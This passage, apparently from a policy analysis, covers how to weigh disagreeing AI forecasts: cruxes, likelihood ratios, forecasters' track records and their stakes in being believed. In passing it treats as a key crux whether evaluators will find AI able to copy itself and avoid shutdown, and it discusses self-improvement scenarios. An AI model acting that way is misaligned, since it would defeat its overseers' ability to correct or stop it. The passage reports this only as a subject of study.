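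In reply, Murray and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses structured expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. The comparison holds only partly, since engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. Still, it suggests gathering data on the steps that could lead to a disaster, even when the disaster itself has never happened. Researchers can measure laboratory skill, safeguard failures and the time companies take to install patches. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines expert judgement with historical cases and the frequency of similar past events. Old cases predate capable AI, so they are a better guide to the baseline risk than to the risk AI adds.

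A chain also leaves out every route to harm that nobody thought of. The malware scenario starts with a deceptive email, so it excludes a criminal who bribes an employee or tampers with a supplier's software. Anthropic's argument about misalignment includes a separate claim that its list of threats is sufficient. If that claim is wrong, the risk could be high even if the rest of the argument is sound. Even if the estimates for the known routes are right, their sum is only a minimum for the total risk.

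Asking experts directly how likely an outcome is, as the Forecasting Research Institute did, covers every route to it but doesn't identify them. Analysts can also add up the risks from the routes they have mapped and compare the two totals. If the experts put the total risk at 1.5% a year and the mapped routes add up to 0.5%, either the experts are overestimating the risk or the analysts have missed something. The analysts can start to find out which by asking the experts what routes they had in mind.

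## Locating why experts read the same data differently

Experts who disagree about AI often argue about the latest benchmark score when they differ over something else, such as how quickly companies adopt new technology. More scores will not settle that disagreement. An analyst who finds where their reasoning diverges can tell an official whether to pay for more data, wait for a particular result, or accept that the choice is political.

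### A procedure for sorting disagreements

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts the premises of an argument into definitions, current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, and judgements about what is desirable. The procedure below adapts this scheme. It treats forecasts as the result of combining current facts with beliefs about cause and effect, and it adds disagreements about what counts as evidence.

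| Possible source | What to ask | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | If both sides replace the disputed word with a description, do they still disagree? | Rewording the question |
| Facts | What does each side believe is true today? | Collecting or checking data |
| Causal model | If both sides accept the same facts, what does each expect to happen next, and why? | Research on the mechanism |
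| Evidence | Which result would change each side's mind? | Agreeing on a test in advance |
| Values | If both sides accept the same forecast, what would each do? | Negotiation or a political decision |

Before looking for the source of a disagreement, the analyst should check that the two conclusions conflict, by asking whether one person could hold both. Koçak and colleagues applied this test to pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments from a podcast. They found a conflict in 82% of the pairs about whether AI threatens human survival, but in only 37% of the pairs about jobs. For example, someone can consistently believe that AI will make society richer and that many clerks will lose their jobs.

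Most disputes have several sources. To find the root disagreements, the analyst checks whether settling one difference would remove another. For example, Koçak and colleagues compared interviews with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio, who both expect AI to eliminate jobs, and found four root disagreements. Two were causal: whether the gains will be widely shared, and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. The other two concerned values: whether the change is desirable despite the harm to social stability, and whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action. Labour statistics could eventually answer the causal questions, but not the questions about values.

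### RAND's three cruxes

Sorting expert disagreements by cause works best on narrow questions. Sarma and colleagues trace disagreement about when AGI will arrive and what it will do to three questions: whether current methods will scale, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how fast capabilities could grow.

On scaling, some experts point out that models have improved predictably as computation and data grew by several orders of magnitude, and they see no reason for this to stop at any particular size. Others expect a limit. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, argues that language models cannot plan and lack an internal model of the world, so developers will need a different design. Some sceptics add that AI built with current methods could not invent that design itself.

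Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. Both sides expect the resulting models to score higher on benchmarks, so higher scores alone will not show which side is right. Analysts would also need to know whether the models can handle unfamiliar problems. No agreed test distinguishes real understanding from skilful recombination of training examples, so the disagreement is partly about evidence.

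People who expect AI to spread quickly cite how fast ChatGPT gained users and argue that very capable AI could solve its own deployment problems. Others reply that regulation, liability, public opposition and the need for robots and factories will slow the spread. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "adoption". Both sides accept the user figures, but the first group counts users, while the second counts organisations that have changed how they work.

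The rest of the diffusion dispute is about causes, and current productivity figures do little to settle it. A technology that later transforms the economy may first need years of investment in training and new equipment, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Flat productivity is therefore consistent with both views. Sarma and colleagues think this question may stay open until people can see how well more capable systems cope with the obstacles to diffusion.

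The takeoff crux is how fast capabilities would grow once AI matched people at key mental tasks. On the gradual view, AI speeds up research slightly, then moderately, then dramatically, and the public can see each stage. On the rapid view, automated research compresses years of progress into months or weeks inside a company before outsiders notice. Others expect superintelligence to arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research, because of shortages of hardware, data or ideas.

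Different definitions of takeoff also cause confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures it by economic output, and calls it slow if output doubles over four years before it doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards.

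The share of AI research that AI does is the most direct evidence on takeoff. But if new ideas are getting harder to find, a rising share may only keep progress at its present pace. Experts can also disagree about what tests of AI on research tasks show. A July 2026 preprint tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, and R&D World took it as a sign that AI able to build its successors may be further off than some executives have said. Someone who expects a rapid takeoff can answer that developers have since released stronger models.

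Sarma and colleagues show how combinations of answers produce four familiar positions.

| Position | Current methods | Spread through the economy | Growth in capability | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Sufficient with small improvements | Probably fast | Fast, as AI speeds up research | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, moderate | Need some new ideas | Uncertain | Gradual | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s |
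| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical | Face fundamental limits | Not central to the position | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | May progress quickly | Slow | Possibly fast inside companies | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

The economic sceptic's date refers to a different event from the others, so it does not necessarily contradict them. Governments would struggle to detect fast progress combined with slow adoption, because an official who watched only jobs and productivity would see little change while capabilities grew rapidly inside a few companies.

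### What the rising capability curve means to each camp

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project see rising scores as progress towards AI that can do AI research. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, ending with models capable enough to overcome the obstacles that others expect to slow AI down. They treat results on programming and research tasks as important evidence and give much less weight to failures at everyday chores.

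This view would be seriously weakened if AI took over most of the research at a leading company and progress did not accelerate. It would also lose support if human researchers kept finding essential new work that AI could not do. The group has moved its dates both later and earlier. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, gives median dates from three of the group's forecasters for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Their medians had moved from 2028, 2031 and 2031 in April 2025 to 2030, 2035 and 2033. A year later, METR's assessment of Anthropic led the group to bring its forecasts forward.

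The best-known rival view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because there are limits to how fast developers can turn models into products, users can learn to work with them, and organisations and laws can adapt.

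On this view, the capability curve covers only the first stage of a long process. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) advise readers not to accept the thesis because of a disappointing model or reject it because of a breakthrough. They do name some evidence that would count against it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In the joint statement, they also accept that their framework will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade.

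Self-improvement has become more prominent in their argument. In 2025 they said little about it, because they thought better technical design could not remove bottlenecks in the outside world. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for evidence on the prospects for self-improvement as they launch a research organisation, STABL. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

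Other researchers expect full automation, but later than the AI Futures Project. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040. Erdil also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil was the lead author of GATE, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a model that combines forecasts of AI capability with the economics of automation.

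Economists who expect slower automation often distinguish between how many tasks AI can do and how much it adds to output. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in an industry instantaneous, while people do the other 20% as slowly as before. Output can then rise at most fivefold, and better scores on the tasks AI already does will add nothing. For these economists, rising scores matter when they show progress on the remaining tasks.

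If AI surpassed every human expert by the end of 2028, that would count against Erdil's forecast but not refute it, because the forecast gives this outcome a 20% chance. AI that could learn unfamiliar jobs from a handful of examples would be an earlier sign that the forecast may be wrong, because bottlenecks might then disappear soon after anyone identified them.

Grouping Erdil with Narayanan and Kapoor as "sceptics" would hide a large disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 14 years away.

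### Why shared data may not bring agreement

Suppose one analyst gives a 70% chance that AI will do most remote office work by 2032, and another gives it 10%. Over the next year, benchmark scores double while productivity hardly changes, and both analysts accept the figures.

If both analysts think this combination is three times as likely if the claim is true, they should both multiply their odds by 3. The first analyst's odds rise from 7:3 to 7:1, a probability of 87.5%. The second's rise from 1:9 to 1:3, or 25%. Both probabilities have risen, but the gap between them has grown slightly, from 60 percentage points to 62.5.

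Now suppose the second analyst pays more attention to the flat productivity figures and thinks the combination is half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then one half, so the odds fall to 1:18, a probability of about 5%. The gap widens to 82 points, although neither analyst has disputed a fact or made a mistake in arithmetic. The table shows what happens if several more years bring equally strong, independent results.

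| Number of results | First analyst, ratio of 3 | Second analyst, ratio of 3 | Second analyst, ratio of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% | 3% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 90% | 0.7% |

Experts who agree on the likelihood ratio eventually reach similar conclusions, even if they start far apart. If two experts remain far apart after years of informative shared data, they probably disagree about what the data mean. The analyst should then ask each of them for a likelihood ratio and the causal story behind it.

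AI experts can keep disagreeing without either side being irrational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start with identical beliefs must end with identical probabilities if they all know one another's current probabilities and know that everyone is rational. AI experts rarely start with identical beliefs, so the theorem gives little reason to expect them to agree.

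### Attempts to resolve the disputes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether extended discussion could narrow disagreements about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the study. Over eight weeks, 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these questions could be answered by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median worried participant spent 31.

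Their estimates barely converged. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The study defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years. Some of the movement had other causes, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said that policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

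One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes, which suggests that the most popular indicators would do little to resolve this disagreement.

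The worried group and the sceptics both saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They differed much more on the consequences. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted real demonstrations of danger. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, so the two groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence.

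Some of the disagreement may not matter for policy. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. An official who agrees can choose a policy without first deciding which estimate is right.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed account of the project. The study was small, and the worried experts were recruited through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community, so they may not represent worried experts generally. It also predates the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. Still, opponents who study a question together often change their minds only a little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects clearly reported a change in beliefs, while 24% reported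 none and 41% said it was complicated.

Experts on automated AI research had similar difficulties at a workshop in July 2025. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe the day-and-a-half meeting, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants often talked past one another because they imagined different ways for automation to unfold:

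- **Explosion:** AI makes research perhaps 20% more productive at first, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times as productive, because each improvement speeds up the next.
- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the research, but the gains are too small to keep progress accelerating, and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, but those it cannot do limit the overall pace. (The name comes from a similar limit in computing.)
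- **Expanding pie:** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

These models can all produce the same early data. The doubled pace of progress that METR estimated at Anthropic could be the start of an explosion. It could also be what Amdahl's law predicts if AI has made half the work nearly instantaneous and left the rest unchanged.

Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the argument, because each side can explain away results that don't fit its view. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects it to the computer. If AI automates more research tasks, someone who expects slow progress can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Nobody can easily tell whether a bottleneck is absent or has not yet begun to matter.

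This conclusion may be too pessimistic. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts in response to METR's assessment, though towards a conclusion it already favoured. Narayanan's exception for recursive self-improvement suggests that some results could also change the other side's views. Toner and colleagues' report summarises a closed discussion, so it is better evidence of which arguments experts use than of how many experts accept each one.

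The workshop also led to a joint statement from *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. Some of the signatories had spent the workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In the statement, they agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI might still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029. None of these predictions could show which camp was right. The AI Futures Project's newer forecast for 2027 gives the two camps something to test much sooner.

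Koçak and colleagues studied disagreements about AI without requiring the opponents to meet. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, with the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. They then used the models to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments and identify the root differences. On existential risk, 40% of the root differences concerned causal claims, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. On jobs, 48% concerned forecasts, 38% causal claims, 8% current facts and 7% values.

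These results support the view that more data about the present will resolve only a small part of the disagreement. However, the speakers were guests on one podcast, and most were not answering one another. The language models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The models also made the harder judgement of which difference lies at the root of a dispute. The scheme has no category for disagreements about what counts as evidence, which were important in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

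### Choosing indicators that discriminate

An indicator can help resolve a dispute only if the two sides expect different results from it. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecaster called Eve puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. Eve thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but would keep the 3% estimate either way. Tracking such attacks may still be useful for other reasons.

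The analyst should therefore ask each side to write down a probability before the data arrive. The table uses invented probabilities for one expert who expects a rapid takeoff and another who considers AI a normal technology. The last two columns show the first expert's probability of each answer divided by the second's.

| Question | Rapid takeoff | Normal technology | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no |
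|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI saturate nearly all the main benchmarks of 2025 by the end of 2028? | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Will the best AI agents still sometimes fail to book a simple flight in 2029? | 60% | 75% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Will a leading developer be improving its models at least four times as fast as before AI helped, by the end of 2027? | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 |
| Will AI alone clearly outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of 2028? | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 0.38 |

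Saturated benchmarks would not favour either analyst, though they might attract the most headlines. A fourfold speed-up would be strong evidence for the rapid-takeoff view, but its absence would be much weaker evidence against that view, because the first analyst had given the speed-up only a 50% chance.

Even with a large ratio, a question can test the wrong part of the disagreement. A fourfold speed-up would be evidence about how fast capabilities grow, but it would not show how quickly hospitals or banks could use the resulting models. To test their views on diffusion, the two sides would need to predict something like the time between a model's release and measurable changes in how those organisations work.

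Consciousness researchers have met a related problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* warns that one theory may confidently predict an experiment's result while its rivals need extra assumptions to predict anything. Opponents may also compromise on a test that matters little to either theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, for instance, implies little about how fast benchmark scores will rise. A supporter could lose a bet on those scores, drop the assumption behind the bet and keep the thesis. Each side should therefore also record how much a wrong prediction would change its main conclusion.

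The analyst can also ask how each side would explain a failed prediction. If agents still cannot book flights in 2029, someone who expects rapid progress might say that the software they use to control a web browser is poor. That explanation is itself a prediction, since it implies that the same model would succeed with better software.

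## Weighing forecasters by their record

When experts cannot agree on how to test their predictions about the future, an official can still check how their earlier predictions turned out. A forecasting question resolves once the outcome is known and someone has applied the rule for judging it. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, but hundreds of people now have a track record on smaller questions, such as test scores and company revenue.

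### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is a common measure for forecasts on yes-or-no questions. The scorer records the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts the forecast probability, and squares the result. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which the AI Digest asked 421 people whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in several areas during 2025. OpenAI raised all three of the levels below.

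| Risk area | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 0.60 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 0.30 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 0.65 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.26 |

The median forecast scored slightly worse than a coin toss, but far better than a forecast of certainty that nothing would change, which would have scored 1. Three questions are too few to judge any forecaster, and OpenAI decided the outcomes itself.

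A forecaster's score needs a comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so a fair comparison needs forecasters who answered the same questions. It can always include two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the recent trend.

These rules are hard to beat. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and 38 of its 172 questions have since resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual participants beat educated members of the public but did not beat either of the simple rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend line. Many of the questions concerned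 slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, which suits simple rules.

A trend line can also be badly wrong. The top score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 24% to 40.7% during 2025. Extending that growth in log-odds gives about 60% for the end of 2026, but the score had already reached 94% by September of that year.

A different test is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, and if their 80% ranges contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Measuring this takes many questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives five 80% ranges, there is about a one-in-four chance that three or fewer will contain the outcome. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without much insight. Someone who gives every day the average chance of rain will be well calibrated, but their forecasts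 won't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

### Recent forecasts against events

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all the forecasts were for far less progress than AI company leaders predict when they warn of imminent superintelligence.

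AI progress has already outpaced several LEAP forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was too low, but the jump was smaller than it looks in percentage terms.

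In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year were 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. During the three weeks the survey was open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's November measurement implies an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours, well above all three medians.

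*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. The table combines some of Todd's cases with results from Epoch AI and LEAP, and with a Metaculus question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024).

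| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 66% (15 Metaculus forecasters) | 40.7% | Too fast |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest survey) | 40.7% | About right |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of LEAP) | 94% by September | Much too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest survey) | 80.9% | Slightly too fast |
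| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest survey) | 82% | Too slow |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest survey) | $30.4 billion | Much too slow |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem, end of 2025 | 2% (AI Digest survey) | About 0.6% | Too fast |
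| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Not expected (most forecasters) | None so far | About right |

Not all of the forecasts were too low, and the same people could be right about benchmarks and wrong about revenue. Forecasters can also be too optimistic about other technologies. In the 2022 tournament, experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

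Todd attributes the slow forecasts partly to doubt in early 2025 that the faster progress of 2024 would continue. Many of Todd's own estimates fell midway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also judged early benchmark gains in percentage points, which made them look smaller than they do in log-odds.

Forecasts about mathematics fared worst. Todd reports that the median researcher in the 2024 edition of AI Impacts' survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that OpenAI's agents reached the solution in 88 hours. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models, as djbinder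 (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that some LEAP panellists cited base rates as a reason to doubt that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem. People had solved only one of the seven since 2000, but that rate is weak evidence about a new kind of solver. A solution before a forecaster's median date does not by itself prove the forecast wrong, because a median leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date. Todd's estimate of a 7% chance by December 2027 is easier to judge, and its Brier score is 0.86.

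The resolution rule can matter as much as the event. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035, but it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The question could stay open for years after mathematicians have accepted the result. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report *Introducing LEAP*, which had presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress when respondents had been forecasting what panellists would later say.

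AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, has done better than most forecasts. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%, and the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90% in August. At 75% of the predicted pace, changes that the scenario fits into 12 months would take 16 months.

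The grade depends on the method of averaging. In February, different methods gave results from 58% to 84%, at which the same 12 months would take between 14 and 21 months. A revised baseline can also change the grade. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that the pace for research uplift was only 17%, largely because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Company revenue was higher than in the scenario, where the largest AI company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by then. The scenario was wrong about public concern, which barely rose, and about China, which has not merged its AI projects.

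### How far a good record carries

A forecaster's record depends partly on which predictions reviewers choose to score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the "loudest" predictions, and only one of its five settled entries came true. Its misses include claims by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. Todd, looking at largely different forecasts, suggests that events company leaders expect in six months tend to happen in six to 18 months. Both findings could be fair, because a hit-or-miss score treats a late prediction like one that never comes true. The ledger marks Amodei wrong for saying that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, yet Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026. Todd's rule is more useful for planning, but he is grading his own forecasts and those of his friends and rivals.

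A forecaster's score also depends on which predictions are counted. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* classed 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Another 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. Leaving out those 22 raises the share to 87%. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, reduces this problem by publishing roughly ten predictions a year and grading all of them. Of 69 forecasts, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

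A forecaster's grade can also depend on when the review is done. In March, *How did Leopold do?* graded the 2024 forecasts of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and called AI revenue the clearest miss. It put revenue at $60 billion at best, against his forecast of $100 billion by mid-2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion between them, so the forecast now looks much better if several companies' revenue can be counted together.

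Even a long list of successful forecasts may be weak evidence of skill, because the outcomes of AI questions are correlated. FrontierMath scores, programming scores, time horizons and revenue all rose faster than expected when progress stayed on its post-2024 trend, so a forecaster could have been right about most of them by making one good guess, that progress would be fast. If the errors on ten questions have a correlation of 0.7 with one another, their average is only as informative as about 1.4 independent questions (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.7)).

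Forecasters also tend to revise their dates in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* found that, of the people it tracked, only Todd moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

A forecaster's skill in one subject may not carry over to others. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo. The essay correctly described chatbots that reason in writing and then become agents, and its estimate of the size of 2024's largest training run was about right. It also predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, neither of which happened as described. Nardo argues that AI's course will depend increasingly on politics, where extending a trend line helps much less. An official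 might therefore trust a forecaster's dates for a capability while discounting their account of how governments will react.

Forecasters' records are least informative about catastrophic risk. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. AI did win gold, which favours the experts by a ratio of 3.7 on that question but does not make their estimates of extinction 3.7 times as credible. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on 2025's questions as those who expected it later.

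Forecasts of an AI catastrophe would take too long to test directly. In the institute's 2023 study, the worried experts gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. If each group spread its risk evenly over 75 years, 18 months without a catastrophe would be only 1.004 times as likely under the sceptics' forecast as under the worried experts' forecast.

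### Allowing for interests

Forecasters often gain from being believed. Company leaders need investors and recruits, which favours bold claims, although they also see models that nobody outside has tested. Evaluators such as METR depend on companies for access, which may make them less critical. Advocates for regulation win attention and donations when danger seems close, while opponents benefit when it seems remote. Investors may talk up companies whose shares they own, or talk down those they have bet against. People who publish a famous scenario have a reason to find that events are following it. The AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have chosen parameters that confirm their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing, although one of them, Lifland, had seen those of a simplified model.

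A forecaster's stake in a prediction is a reason to ask how likely they would be to make it if it were false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will automate most office work within five years, and a chief executive who sells AI predicts that it will. If the executive would make that prediction with 90% probability when it is true and 60% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the official should raise the estimate to 39%. The same prediction would be stronger evidence from an economist with no stake, whose probabilities might be 60% and 15%. That ratio is 4, which would raise the official's estimate from 30% to 63%.

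Statements against a speaker's interest, such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report, deserve more weight. Hard evidence is useful whoever presents it. A reader who distrusts Anthropic's predictions can still use the revenue figures in its securities filing, because false figures there carry legal penalties.

If people always overstate a gain by the same factor, the estimate of how fast it is growing is unaffected. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The gain over working without AI therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. If staff always report twice the true gain, the true figures are 0.125 and 1.5, and the doubling time is the same. If they were accurate at first but later reported twice the true gain, the gain rose only sixfold and doubled every 2.7 months. The AI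 Futures Project uses this argument but still assumes slower growth, partly because the later survey followed an unusually strong model. The earlier survey also covered only heavy users of Claude Code, so the two figures are not fully comparable.

Forecasts can also change what they predict, a problem that Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. If investors believe that AI will soon do most office work, they may pay for the data centres that bring it about. Warnings can instead make the predicted event less likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% annual chance of an AI-assisted biological attack, and developers respond with safeguards that prevent one. Each year without an attack will then count against the forecaster, even though the warning worked.

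The AI Futures Project avoids part of this problem by forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. This condition makes the forecast more useful for comparing policies, but if development were deliberately slowed, nobody could tell whether the forecast had been right. A forecaster who warns of an attack can make the warning easier to grade by naming signs that should appear even if precautions succeed, such as an increase in blocked attempts.

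## Writing the judgement so that a decision maker can check it

Readers can grade a forecast, or learn much from it, only if its author wrote down what should happen, by when and why. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded the following year, and its search for the weapons failed. Broniatowski's *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* (2019) notes that the US Senate criticised the agencies for failing to "explain the details of the reporting". Most decision makers know more about policy than about an analyst's methods, so they cannot supply the missing details.

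### What the official should find on the page

A judgement that an official can check has six parts:

- the observation, including who measured what and when
- the limits of the measurement
- the projection, with its assumptions and what follows if they are wrong
- the risk judgement, which connects the projection to a harm
- the strongest rival reading, in terms its supporters would accept
- the evidence that would change the author's mind.

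Keeping the parts separate lets a reader accept some and reject others, as officials can with METR's findings on Anthropic.

Official standards call for most of these parts. American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It requires them to put the main message first, distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, name developments that would alter their view, and explain any change from earlier assessments. An AI analyst whose estimate has risen should therefore say whether the models improved or the evaluator changed the test.

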